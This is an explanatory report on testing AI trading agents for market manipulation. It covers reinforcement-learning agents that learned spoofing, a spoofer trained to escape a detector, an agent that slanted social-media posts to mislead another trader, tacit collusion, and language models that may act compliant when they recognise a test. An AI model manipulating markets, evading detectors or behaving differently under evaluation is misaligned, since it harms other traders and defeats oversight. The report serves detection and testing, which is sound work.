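The researchers calculated the best action from a complete description of the model instead of training an agent by trial and error, so training length doesn't matter. The grid has no background agents because its rules specify what spoofing achieves. The researchers say they chose a grid on which manipulation could emerge, and that it might not emerge on a more complex one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reward can determine whether spoofing is worthwhile, but it is no evidence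 of how often real agents would discover spoofing.

Mizuta's genetic algorithm, described in the first section, did have other traders to influence. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, it found a pump-and-dump, in which a trader pushes the price up and then sells to the people who followed. The pattern came from feedback with trend-following traders in the artificial market, so it would probably disappear without them. Mizuta bred strategies only for profit and did not establish how much breeding it takes to find the pattern.

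### An agent that found spoofing by itself

David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* is the clearest example of retraining as a search. Byrd used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each action in each situation. Seven yes-or-no conditions described the situation, such as whether the agent held shares and whether the price had moved since its last order. There were six possible actions:

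- buy at once;
- place a bid slightly below the market;
- cancel that bid and place a new one near the current price;
- sell everything;
- cancel all waiting orders;
- do nothing.

The policy therefore fits in a table of 768 numbers (128 situations times six actions). The reward was the dollar gain or loss on each completed sale, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. It included no term for spoofing. The agent trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more. Byrd repeated this ten times for each version.

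Byrd compared a trading agent with two scripted traders, one honest and one that spoofed, and with a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell or wait. A neural network trained on a scripted spoofer's orders scored each trader's recent actions from 0 to 1 for how closely they resembled spoofing.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Spoofing score | Average daily result of traders who read the book |
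|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, honest | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Scripted, spoofing | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning, restricted actions | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learning, all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, steered through its choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |
| Learning, steered through its reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |

With all six actions available, the agent learned to spoof. Byrd then steered new copies away from spoofing in two ways. The first made the agent less likely to choose an action that would raise its spoofing score. The second multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by one minus the score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.8 counted as $20. Both versions stayed profitable and had much lower spoofing scores.

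The steered agents may not have traded honestly. They earned about 40 times as much as the honest script, and the traders who read the order book lost about 50 times as much to them as they did when the honest script was trading. Some of that profit may come from conduct the network had not learned to recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can inhibit only behaviour it recognises.

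The spoofing depended on the ten background agents that read the order book, because they were the main source of the agent's profit. Order size also mattered. The agent made $23,644 a day with bids for 750 shares, $120,997 with 1,500 and $61,764 with 2,500. The agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while those of the fastest book reader took at least 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. A slower agent would have less time to cancel a false bid before somebody filled it, so the agent might not learn to spoof at all. Ten days of training were enough to fill in a table of 768 numbers, but a large neural network in a noisier market could need far more, so a ten-day test of one might find no manipulation.

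*The Agentic Regulator* groups this result with the model that disguised its spoofing as market making. But *Learning Not to Spoof* describes that model as a spoofer trained to escape a detector. The experiment therefore shows how spoofing can adapt to detection, and is much weaker evidence about whether an agent trained only for profit would start spoofing.

### Language models with ordinary trading tasks

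*TradeGauntlet* reports 1,680 simulated 12-minute sessions with two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders, its trades and the reasons for any rejected order, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 units cheaply or to act as a market maker without building up a large holding. The tests used markets in which liquidity disappeared, a trend reversed or the price jumped.

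Neither model triggered an alert while buying. As market makers, they triggered only one kind, a self-match, in which a new order traded with the model's own earlier quote. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions with no controls and no instruction about conduct. A one-sentence reminder reduced that to 2 of 30. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions with and without the reminder. A self-match looks like a wash trade in the log, but these were probably accidents by a model that had lost track of its quotes.

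When the simulator rejected self-matching orders before they reached the market, the alerts fell to zero, because an alert needs a trade. Sonnet still tried to trade with itself 16 times. A tester who wants to know what the agent tries to do, and not just what the controls let through, has to record rejected orders too or switch the controls off.

The study observed the agents and also provoked them to some extent, by sometimes stressing the market and sometimes making simulated prices respond to the balance of the order book. This price response made no detectable difference to the market-making alerts. The results don't show that these models wouldn't spoof for profit. The models didn't see results from earlier sessions, so they had little chance to learn that false bids are profitable. They had ordinary tasks, with no reward for each extra dollar, and the researchers had switched off their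 extended reasoning. The effect of the reminder on Sonnet suggests that instructions matter as much to a language model as the reward does to a learning agent, so a firm should repeat the test whenever it rewrites the prompt.

The researchers also asked Sonnet to design strategies that would get past the surveillance rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. Two automated search programs found strategies that the rules missed. Sonnet's refusals are weak evidence about how it would trade, because a model may recognise an explicit request for spoofing and still end up doing something similar while pursuing an ordinary sales target.

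For provoking an agent, the study offers a useful measure. The tester runs the same scenario twice, once with background prices that respond to the book and once with prices that ignore it, and compares the agent's final wealth V:

D = V(responding) − V(not responding)

In the earlier example of the false bid, D is $1. The tester can change the market step by step and see where D grows. A positive D only shows that the agent gained from moving the price. A large genuine bid can do that too, so the tester still has to examine the orders.

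### An agent that learned to steer its posts

Traders can also manipulate a price with words, by spreading exaggerated good news about a share and selling once others have bought. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning agent two outputs. The first was how many shares to buy or sell. The second was a number from −1 to 1 for how positive its next social-media post should sound, which a small language model used to write the post. The agent's only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

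A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, classified each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. While these two traded, the simulator replayed real Nasdaq orders in nine securities on five days.

The agent earned an average of $533 a session when it could not post and $803, about 50% more, when it could. The second trader's losses were 14% larger when the agent could post. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence the second trader's behavior to its own profit, though nobody had told it what its outputs meant.

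The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the 50% gain is limited. Profits varied by roughly $1,900 from run to run. If the 180 runs in each condition were independent, the $270 difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could explain. Comparing the same securities on the same days might give a clearer answer. Byrd also measured this effect only on the hour that the agent had practised on. In a separate test without the second trader, the agent's average profit was about $518 on the practised hour and $20 on a later half-hour.

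The result also depends on a second trader that can't learn. Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can, to find how much manipulation it takes before that trader starts to ignore the feed. Adding a penalty for misleading posts would change the agent's incentive, and training on more than one hour might too. Still, the experiment shows that a test that records only orders could miss manipulation, because the agent's trades could look ordinary while its posts mislead. The tester therefore has to record everything the agent can send.

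### Collusion between learning agents

In each of these experiments, at most one agent was learning, so none could have revealed tacit collusion. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies tacit collusion using several Q-learning speculators who know what an asset is worth. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who don't react to information about the asset. A market maker sets the price, balancing the cost of holding the asset against the risk of mispricing it.

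Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $10 is worth $11, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents. The table shows what one of them earns.

| Shares it buys | If the other buys 250 | If the other buys 350 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | $125 | $100 |
| 350 | $140 | $105 |

Each of two competing speculators earns more by buying 350, whatever the other does, so both buy 350 and make $105 each. If both hold back, they make $125 each, and the price reflects less of what they know. Dou and colleagues found that their algorithms often learned to hold back without communicating, and did so in two ways.

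When noise trading was low and prices were not very efficient, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy. Each limited its trading as long as the price stayed near the level expected when all of them did so. If the price moved too far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut all their profits. The threat of this punishment deterred each algorithm from trading aggressively on its own.

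When noise trading was high, nobody could tell a rival's extra purchases from random ones, so this strategy couldn't work. The algorithms still held back, because of a flaw in how they learned. After each trade, a Q-learning agent updates its estimate of what an action earns. Ignoring future rewards, the update is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

where α, the forgetting rate, sets how much the latest result counts. Suppose the agent estimates that buying 350 shares earns $140 and buying 250 earns $125. Random trades by others then turn one purchase of 350 into a $60 loss. If α is 0.5, the estimate falls to $40, and the agent stops buying 350 and may never find out that the loss was bad luck. If α is 0.05, the estimate falls only to $130, and the agent carries on. Larger trades have more variable results, so the algorithms drop them more often. Dou and colleagues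 call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

The result depends heavily on the tester's settings. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein shows that the algorithms' profits were above the competitive level at low and high noise but not in between, so a tester who chose a middle value would find no collusion. More noise weakens collusion based on price triggers and strengthens collusion that comes from biased learning. A higher forgetting rate also strengthens the biased-learning kind, while the price-trigger kind needs the forgetting rate and the exploration rate (how often the agent tries something new) to suit each other. Dou and colleagues also gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings, which they say helps both kinds of collusion, though it isn't strictly necessary. They describe their work as a qualitative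 proof of concept, so its profit figures shouldn't be used as forecasts for a real market.

A firm can use part of this design by running several copies of its own agent in the same market and comparing their profits with those expected under full competition and under a perfect cartel. If the copies earn more than competitors would, the tester can force one copy to trade aggressively for a single period. Retaliation by the others would suggest a price-trigger strategy. If they don't react, biased learning is more likely, and a lower forgetting rate may remove it. Identical copies probably overstate the risk of collusion with other firms' agents, but they are realistic for a firm that runs the same agent on several accounts.

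### Agents that plan a bubble together

The speculators in that study only reacted to past results. In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave them a planning module that estimates how today's trades will affect later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs with too little capital to correct every mispricing.

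In Goldstein's account, the asset's value rises and the speculators buy together, pushing the price above its true value. The positive-feedback investors follow. The speculators then sell as the price returns to its true value, profiting at the expense of those investors. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes this as coordination to manipulate positive-feedback investors.

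This kind of cooperation is harder to sustain than simply trading less. Once a large bubble exists, each speculator gains by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little to take away from a speculator that stopped cooperating. According to Dou, the algorithms overcame both problems without communicating, by using more elaborate price triggers.

Unlike Mizuta's single trader, these speculators had to coordinate their pump-and-dump, but both results depend on traders who follow the price. Dou reports that the algorithms converged on creating bubbles when feedback trading was strong, so the bubbles might never appear in a simulator with few momentum traders. The learning method also matters, since Goldstein notes that the purely reactive algorithms behaved differently. A firm that adds a planning module to an agent that has already passed should therefore repeat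 the search, even if the reward hasn't changed.

Goldstein argues that results like these should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because AI agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. That is a fair point about a simple Q-learning table. But the same behavior can earn different profits in markets an agent can't tell apart, and a learning agent adjusts its behavior according to its profits. A language model may also be able to tell from its prompt or the data that it is in a test.

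### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no manipulation, there may be none to find, the search may have been too small, or manipulation may be unprofitable in that particular market. The agent's log looks the same in all three cases.

The high-volatility market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, where no method found a profitable round trip, shows how a search can miss something that is there. The expected cash flow of a round trip in their model is

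E[X] = −[ Σₜ f(vₜ) · (vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T) + κ · Σₜ vₜ² ]

where f(vₜ) is the lasting price change from the trade at step t and κ sets the cost of trading quickly. The first part is a gain when the trader moves the price up and then sells more than it buys. Volatility appears nowhere in the formula, so a round trip that makes money on average in a calm market also makes money on average in a volatile one. Random price changes hid the profit from the learning agent but did not remove it. An agent with much more data might have found it.

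A trading agent can need thousands of simulated runs to learn that manipulation pays. Suppose a false bid earns $1 on average, but random price movements give the profit of a single run a standard deviation of about $50. After 100 runs, the average profit still has a standard error of $5, which is too large to detect a $1 gain. After 10,000 runs, the standard error is 50 cents and the gain begins to show. A tester can find it much sooner by running the same simulated day with and without the bid, but the agent has no such comparison to learn from. If the tester's paired runs show that manipulation pays and the agent hasn't learned it, the agent may still learn it with more training, which live trading might supply.

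The strategy a search finds can also depend on where it starts. Tsaknaki and colleagues ran their optimisation program from 500 random starting strategies to calculate the best possible round trip, because the program could get stuck on a mediocre one. The results varied. A tester who retrains an agent only once, from a single starting point, runs the same risk.

A tester can work out which explanation is most likely in three steps:

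1. Repeat the earlier check with a scripted spoofer, this time adding scripts for other kinds of manipulation. If none of them pays, the tester has to fix the market before blaming or clearing the agent. The scripts cover only tricks that somebody has thought of.
2. Train a simple agent that is known to find spoofing, such as Byrd's, in the same market. If the scripts profit and this agent still learns nothing, the training was probably too short or the market too noisy.
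3. Start the tested design from a policy that already manipulates, and let it go on learning. If it keeps manipulating, the conduct is profitable and stable for this design, and the original search failed to reach it. If it stops, the design is less likely to adopt the conduct in this market.

The third step should be repeated several times with different random seeds, because a single false bid that happens to trade at a large loss can make the agent give up spoofing, just as one unlucky purchase made the speculators in noisy markets give up aggressive trading.

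## Deciding what counts as a fail

Every search leaves a log of the agent's orders, trades and cancellations, and the tester needs a rule that turns this log into a pass or a fail. The obvious rule is to run market-surveillance software on the log and fail the agent if it raises an alert. RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm in the EU or the UK to have such software, and exchanges and some regulators have their own. According to its *Market Watch 67*, the FCA receives about 150 million order-book messages a day and runs its own algorithms on them to find spoofing, wash trading and attempts to move closing prices.

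### How surveillance software raises an alert

An alert rule usually combines a pattern, some thresholds, a look-back window and a comparison with other traders. A simple rule for spoofing might raise an alert if all of these are true:

- The trader has orders waiting on one side of the book, trades on the other side, and then cancels the waiting orders (the pattern).
- The cancelled orders made up at least 30% of the shares on their side (a threshold).
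- All of this happened within 60 seconds (the look-back window).
- The trader cancelled a larger share of its orders that day than 95% of similar traders did (the peer comparison).

In the first section's example, the agent's bid for 2,000 shares is 62.5% of the 3,200 shares bid for. If the agent sells its shares and cancels the bid within ten seconds, and cancels more than its peers, the rule raises an alert.

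A bad choice for any of these numbers can make the rule useless. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* describes a few firms that looked for insider dealing only in the 24 hours before news came out, though an insider might have known for much longer. Some firms also left cancelled and amended orders out of their monitoring, which would clear every spoofer in a simulator.

The indicators attached to the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation are broader than any one rule. The indicator on orders removed before execution, for example, also covers changes in how the whole order book appears, so it includes a false bid one cent below the best one. Another covers trading over a short period that moves the price, which then reverses. A separate European Union regulation links the indicators to named practices, several of which leave clear traces in a log.

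| Practice | What the trader does | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Layering and spoofing | Places several orders or large ones on one side to get a trade on the other, then removes them | Many cancelled orders for each trade |
| Momentum ignition | Starts or strengthens a trend so that others extend it, then trades at the better price | The same ratio, perhaps with unusual order sizes |
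| Quote stuffing | Sends, changes or cancels so many orders that others slow down | Bursts of messages |
| Marking the close | Trades at the reference time to raise, lower or hold the closing price | Orders near the close that are large for the market |
| Wash trades | Arranges trades that leave ownership or risk unchanged | The same few parties trading with each other repeatedly |

Changes to the list took effect on 5 August 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), firms and investigators may calculate the indicators over periods shorter or longer than a day, particularly for algorithmic trading, and a partial reversal of a price change counts. The shorter periods matter for fast agents. Suppose an agent sends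 10,000 orders a day and normally cancels 90% of them. If it cancels 199 of 200 orders in one five-minute burst, its cancellation rate is 99.5% for those five minutes but only 90.2% for the day.

### What an alert is for

There is a good case for using alerts as the criterion. The software already exists, compliance staff know how to read its output, and the firm will apply the same rules to the agent when it trades live. An agent that constantly sets off alerts is a nuisance to deploy even if it never manipulates the market. Alerts can also catch manipulation that isn't profitable in the simulator. If a trained policy places false bids in a market where no other trader uses the order book, its profits look normal, but the pattern is still in the log.

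However, an alert only starts an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), which covers the reporting of suspicious trading, describes alerts as indicating activities "requiring further analysis", and requires people to do some of that analysis. Its recitals add that firms and exchanges should judge each case on its facts rather than report every order that triggers an alert. *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2020) explains that RTS 6 also requires a firm to check an alert against its other relevant trading. The agent may have cancelled its large bid because the price of a related future had just dropped. A rule that fails an agent on the alert alone skips the analysis that could reveal such a reason.

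The 2016 regulation also requires systems that can analyse both rejected and cancelled orders. Testers should check rejected orders too, to catch attempts at manipulation that the simulator blocked, such as the self-matches in *TradeGauntlet*.

### How many alerts to allow

If the software raises an alert on 2% of an honest agent's trading days, the agent will set off about 20 alerts over 1,000 simulated days. Its chance of setting off none is 0.98^1000, or roughly 2 in a billion, so a rule that allows no alerts would fail essentially every honest agent. Even a 30-day test would fail 45% of them, and 30 days are far too few to find rare misconduct.

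The tester could let an agent pass with some alerts. To see the drawback, compare the honest agent with two spoofers, one that spoofs on an average of 20 days in 1,000 and one that spoofs on an average of 5. Suppose the software raises an alert on 80% of days with spoofing and on 2% of other days, independently from day to day.

| Alerts allowed in 1,000 days | Honest agent fails | Agent that spoofs on 20 days passes | Agent that spoofs on 5 days passes |
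|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost always | Almost never | Almost never |
| 20 | 44% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 25 | 11% | 4% | 64% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 19% | 91% |
| 35 | 0.07% | 50% | 99% |

A limit of 25 works tolerably against the frequent spoofer but very poorly against the rare one. More data helps, and with 10,000 days and a limit of 220, the honest agent fails about 7% of the time and the rare spoofer passes about 11% of the time. But simulating ten times as many days may be impractical with a large learned simulator.

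Counting alerts is a poor way to use them, because it treats them as interchangeable. A tester with 25 alerts can have someone examine each one. The agent that spoofs on 5 days in 1,000 has about a 2% chance of triggering no alert on any of those days. If the reviewer recognises spoofing, the test therefore catches that agent about 98% of the time, compared with 36% under the 25-alert limit. The quality of the review matters much more than the number of alerts.

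### Thresholds from real markets

Even if the software raises an alert on 2% of an honest agent's live trading days, the rate may be different in a simulator. In Wang and Wellman's simulated market, the background traders dealt in single units, so an ordinary bid for 300 shares would exceed any threshold based on typical order size. Peer comparisons have the same problem, because an honest market maker will look like an outlier if its only peers are zero-intelligence traders.

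Small errors in the simulated alert rate can change the verdict. If the simulator raises the honest agent's alert rate from 2% to 3%, the agent breaches a limit of 30 alerts about 45% of the time instead of 1.3%. If the simulator lowers the rate to 1%, the agent that spoofs on 20 days passes about 83% of the time instead of 19%.

The FCA has warned firms against copying each other's surveillance settings. Markets Media's *A Closer Look at Effective Surveillance* explains that a calibration that suits a firm's peers may not suit the firm, which has to show how and why it chose each parameter. For the same reason, settings copied from an exchange may not suit a simulator. A tester can adjust the thresholds until an honest market maker triggers alerts as often in the simulator as it does live, but the rules are then no longer the ones the agent will face, which weakens one of the main reasons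 for using the surveillance software. I expect most testers to need both the live settings, to predict the compliance team's workload, and the adjusted ones, to judge the agent.

### How accurate alerts are

Published figures on accuracy are patchy. Informa Connect describes a survey of 17 banks that raised over 40 million alerts on trades and electronic messages in a year. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, they raised 11 million alerts and sent regulators one suspicious transaction report for every 12,000. Informa Connect calls this a false positive rate of 99.99%. *Survey Sees Compliance "Alert Fatigue"* (Lambert, 2025) reports on another survey, by Datos Insights and Eventus, which sells surveillance software. Over 70% of the 20 banks and brokers surveyed had false positive rates above 25%, a range that includes both 30% and 99.99%.

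Suppose traders manipulate on 1 day in 10,000, and the software has the error rates assumed above. In a million trading days it would raise 80 correct alerts and about 20,000 false ones, so only one alert in 250 would be correct. This is mostly because manipulation is rare. An alert is much stronger evidence in a simulator where the tester has deliberately made manipulation profitable, so these numbers don't show that alert rules are useless.

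The surveys also count what reviewers reported, which may not have been manipulation. They leave out manipulators who never triggered an alert, and those are the ones that matter for a false pass. Much of the experience behind the figures also concerns insider dealing, which was involved in over 87% of the suspicious transaction reports filed in the UK in 2024, according to A-Team Insight. In a survey covered by Markets Media's *Compliance in Focus*, 41% of respondents said that order-book manipulation was the hardest abuse to detect, and 32% said it produced the most false positives.

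Missing alerts can also have a technical cause. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes a firm that believed for several years that it was monitoring all its trading on one venue, when part of that trading never reached its monitoring software. Alerts on the other trades falsely reassured the firm. The FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested their alerts, and about half of them concentrated on calibrating parameters, according to Stephenson Harwood. Calibration cannot reveal missing data. Before relying on a clean result, a tester should therefore run a known manipulator, such as the scripted spoofer, through the same pipeline as a positive control and check that it sets off the alert.

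Alerts are probably weakest when a trader manipulates one market to profit in another. In 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), more than 80% of firms rated their surveillance of abuse across products as "Developing" or "Basic". An agent that bangs the close to benefit a derivative position could easily pass a test that relies on such software, even if the simulator includes the derivative.

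### A learned recogniser

Instead of writing rules, the tester can train a network on examples of manipulation and fail the agent if its orders resemble them. Byrd's recogniser, the network that scored the agents in the previous section, processed each trader's actions in blocks of 20 because their order matters. Buying shares, placing three bids, selling the shares and then cancelling the bids looks like spoofing, but the same actions in a different order may not.

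On simulated data kept out of training, the best networks were nearly perfect. The network Byrd chose missed 1 of about 17,000 spoofing blocks and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 blocks without spoofing. Even at that error rate, a rule that allows no flags would fail honest agents in long tests. An honest agent that takes 10,000 actions a day produces 500,000 blocks in 1,000 days, so it could receive about 36 false flags.

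The result also makes the method look better than it is. All the spoofing examples came from one scripted trader with varying settings, and the network only had to distinguish that script from the other traders in the market. None of those traders was a market maker, the honest participant most likely to look like a spoofer. The final network used only the type and direction of each action and ignored size and price. That was enough in *Learning Not to Spoof*, but on a real exchange the size of a bid is much of what makes it misleading.

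Real examples of manipulation would help, but they are biased towards cases that somebody caught. Byrd cites researchers who trained detectors on days that Chinese regulators had identified in enforcement actions. An agent trained against a known detector may learn conduct the detector misses, so the tester should keep the detector that decides the verdict out of the agent's training.

### Expert review of sampled episodes

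A surveillance analyst can also review the trading directly, whether or not the software raised an alert. This is the only one of these methods that might detect a trick nobody has described before. An analyst can't review every episode in a large test, so the choice of episodes matters. If an agent spoofs in 1 episode in 1,000, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a spoofing episode. It is better to review the episodes with the largest cancelled orders or the most surprising profits, plus a random sample to catch what those filters miss.

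Reviewers make mistakes too, but a simulator lets the tester measure how often. The tester mixes episodes from an honest market maker and from the scripted spoofer in with the agent's, without telling the reviewers which is which. If the reviewers judge 15% of the honest episodes to be manipulation, the firm should discount their verdict on the agent accordingly.

Reviewers can also read the reasons a language-model agent gives for its orders, but they shouldn't rely on those reasons. The AFM cites research in which language models under pressure left out relevant details or rationalised questionable actions. It also notes that a model sometimes appears compliant because it recognises that it is being evaluated.

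### Removing the cancelled orders

The counterfactual profit test reruns a simulated day to find out whether the agent's profit depended on orders it never traded:

1. Run the simulated day and record the agent's final wealth, V.
2. Delete every order that the agent cancelled before any of it traded.
3. Run the day again with the same random numbers, sending only the remaining orders at their original times, and record the final wealth, V₀.
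4. Repeat this over many days and average the difference, C = V − V₀.

In the earlier example, the false bid raised the agent's proceeds from $1,000 to $1,001, so C is $1. The agent must not choose its orders again in the second run, since it might place another false bid. If one of its remaining orders no longer trades, the tester values the unsold shares by a rule chosen beforehand, such as using the best bid at the end of the episode.

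A positive C does not prove spoofing, because background traders who read the book also respond to an honest market maker's quotes, including the ones it later cancels. The tester therefore needs the honest market maker's C as a baseline. The tester also needs to average C over many days, because an honest agent can have a positive C on one day. For example, it may place a genuine bid, sell something at the slightly better price that results, and cancel the bid when bad news arrives. Honest agents shouldn't profit this way consistently.

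False bids that trade by accident are harder to handle, because the test doesn't delete them. Byrd suspects that such accidents caused his unrestricted agent's rare but catastrophic losses. Partly filled orders raise the same problem. A tester can run a second version of the test that also deletes filled orders, and compare the two results.

The bigger weakness is that C depends on how accurately the simulator models the price response. If no background trader reads the order book, C is zero even for the most blatant spoofer, though an alert would still catch that agent. The test is also little use for detecting manipulation with genuine trades, such as banging the close, because removing a profitable trade always reduces profit.

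There is little evidence for the method. The closest is Byrd's pair of scripts, in which the spoofing script earned about 94 times as much as the honest one. That gap suggests the signal can be very large, but the scripts also sell at different times because only the spoofing script has a stop-loss. No one deleted orders from a single script and reran it.

### Where intent comes in

None of these criteria measures intent directly, though some come closer than others. An alert or a recogniser matches a pattern, which suits the European definition better than the American one. Byrd's labels reflect the intent of the person who wrote the spoofing script, not that of the tested agent. Expert reviewers infer intent from the pattern of orders and fills, much as the CFTC does.

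The counterfactual test measures how much the agent gained from its cancelled orders, which is evidence of a motive, if not of a plan. For the American rule, the tester can also run the experiment from the first section to check whether the agent cancels because its own sale has gone through. The European rule doesn't require profit, since an order can mislead others without earning anything. The tester can measure that effect with the same pair of runs by comparing the prices other traders paid with and without the cancelled orders.

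| Criterion | How it handles intent | Likely false pass | Likely false alarm | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts allowed | Ignores it | Conduct outside the known patterns | Almost any honest agent in a long test | Surveys of false positives, none of missed cases |
| Limited number of alerts | Ignores it | An agent that spoofs rarely | Simulated flow that trips real thresholds | As above |
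| Learned recogniser | Copies it from the training labels | Conduct unlike the examples | Honest market makers missing from training | Near perfect on one scripted spoofer |
| Expert review | Infers it from the pattern | Episodes nobody sampled | Reviewers who distrust all cancellations | Measurable with disguised controls |
| Counterfactual profit | Shows a motive | Simulated traders who ignore the book | Honest quotes that also move prices | Indirect, from Byrd's two scripts |

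The criteria are most useful when they disagree. If an agent triggers alerts but its C is no higher than an honest market maker's, the reviewer should first suspect the thresholds, then check whether anyone in that market could have been fooled. If C is high and there are no alerts, the agent may be doing something that the live software would also miss, and the firm shouldn't deploy it until someone can explain how it makes its profit.

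## Checking simulated results against the live market

Whichever criterion the tester picks, they apply it to orders that the agent sent in a simulated market. The difference between how an agent behaves or fares in simulation and in the live market is called the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. Closing this gap is harder in finance than in many other fields because, as *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, a developer has to imitate a random market and also check the imitation against real data.

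For a manipulation test, a difference in conduct between simulation and live trading matters more than a difference in profit. An agent that earns half as much live may still send the same lawful orders, and one that earns the same may have started to spoof. A tester can't measure the difference in conduct before the agent goes live, but can measure four things that cause it.

### Four causes and how to measure them

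The simulated price may move more or less than the real one after the same order. A firm that already trades can simulate its own past orders and compare the predicted price changes with the actual ones. Suppose it bought 1% of a day's volume in a share on 200 occasions, each time over a tenth of the day. The simulator predicts an average rise of 10 basis points, and the real average was 13. If the share's daily volatility is 2%, other trading moves its price by about 63 basis points in a tenth of a day. The average of 200 purchases then has a standard error of 4.5 basis points, so the simulator could easily be right. Cutting the error to 1 basis point would take about 4,000 purchases, or fewer if the firm subtracts the movement of a share index.

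Those purchases don't test how the simulated price responds to resting orders. To test that, the firm can look up large, genuine bids it left in the order book and compare the real price a second later with the simulator's prediction.

The other traders may also differ from the simulated ones, or change after the test. To check, the tester can find every moment in a month when bids made up over 70% of the waiting shares, and count how often the price rose next. If it rose 62% of the time both in the simulator and on the exchange, but only 55% of the time on the exchange six months later, real traders probably rely on the order book less than the simulated ones do. Noble and colleagues estimated their simulator's parameters on separate six-month windows and found that the probabilities of events barely changed, while the time between events shifted with market activity. Market-wide averages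 cannot show whether traders have learned to recognise a particular agent, so the firm also has to compare the market's response to the agent's first few hundred live orders with its response to the latest.

Fills and delays are easier to measure, because the firm can log them. Noble and colleagues found that events on the exchange were often about 29 microseconds apart, the time a fast trader needs to see a change and respond. About a quarter arrived too soon to be reactions to the previous event. Some of these came from traders racing to act on the same signal, and a simulator that spaces events evenly overstates how often an agent wins such races.

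Language models can take much longer to trade than other programs. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, ran trading programs with real money and found that one based on the language model Qwen took 151 seconds on average between deciding and trading, while three machine-learning programs took 11 to 14 seconds. If a simulator freezes the market while the model thinks, the agent can cancel a false bid before anyone fills it. In the live market, other traders would have minutes to fill it. An agent that learned to spoof in the frozen market might therefore fail the test for conduct that would lose money in the live market.

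Finally, the agent that goes live may differ slightly from the one that passed. The tester can check by giving both copies the same 1,000 recorded situations and comparing their orders. Two copies of a fixed policy without random choices should always agree, but a language-model agent may respond differently to the same situation. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) repeated identical financial tasks 16 times at a setting meant to remove randomness. Two small models always produced the same output, but a model with 120 billion parameters reached only 12.5% consistency. They cite research that attributes such differences to the number of requests a server processes together. If so, an agent's answers could depend on how busy its provider is.

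The tasks involved company filings and database queries, and two differently worded replies can contain the same order, so a trading agent may be more consistent than 12.5% suggests. The tester should first measure how often the tested copy agrees with itself. If it does so on 92% of the situations, a deployed copy that agrees with it on 91% is probably unchanged, while agreement on only 80% would need an explanation.

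Sometimes an agent behaves differently in the live market because its owner has changed how it trades. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a software engineer whose agent kept choosing safe, well-known shares until he repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. A test of the cautious version would not have covered the riskier one he wanted.

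### Positive controls from enforcement cases

A positive control is a known manipulator that the tester puts through the whole test, like the scripted spoofer in earlier sections. Testers can also base controls on enforcement cases, which involve conduct they did not invent. According to *Learning Not to Spoof*, the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020. Three older cases have public records detailed enough to turn into scripts.

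*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) recounts that Michael Coscia received a three-year prison sentence for placing large futures orders in 2011 that he never intended to trade. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 2017, his programs placed a small order on one side of the book and large ones on the other. They cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, when one of them partly filled, or when the small order had filled completely. The court also reported that about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. A programmer could rebuild his strategy in an afternoon and run it in a simulated market. If the rebuilt version's large orders fill 5% of the time, either the script or the simulated market is wrong.

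The CFTC's 2015 complaint against Navinder Sarao describes a program that kept four to six large sell orders in the E-Mini book, each one price level apart and the nearest at least three levels above the best offer. When the price moved, the program moved the orders to stay that far from the best offer. On 6 May 2010 it ran for over two hours and changed the orders more than 19,000 times, and its orders at times made up over a quarter of the sell orders in the book. Because the program mostly modified orders instead of cancelling them, a test using it would expose surveillance software that ignores amendments, a fault the FCA has found at some firms.

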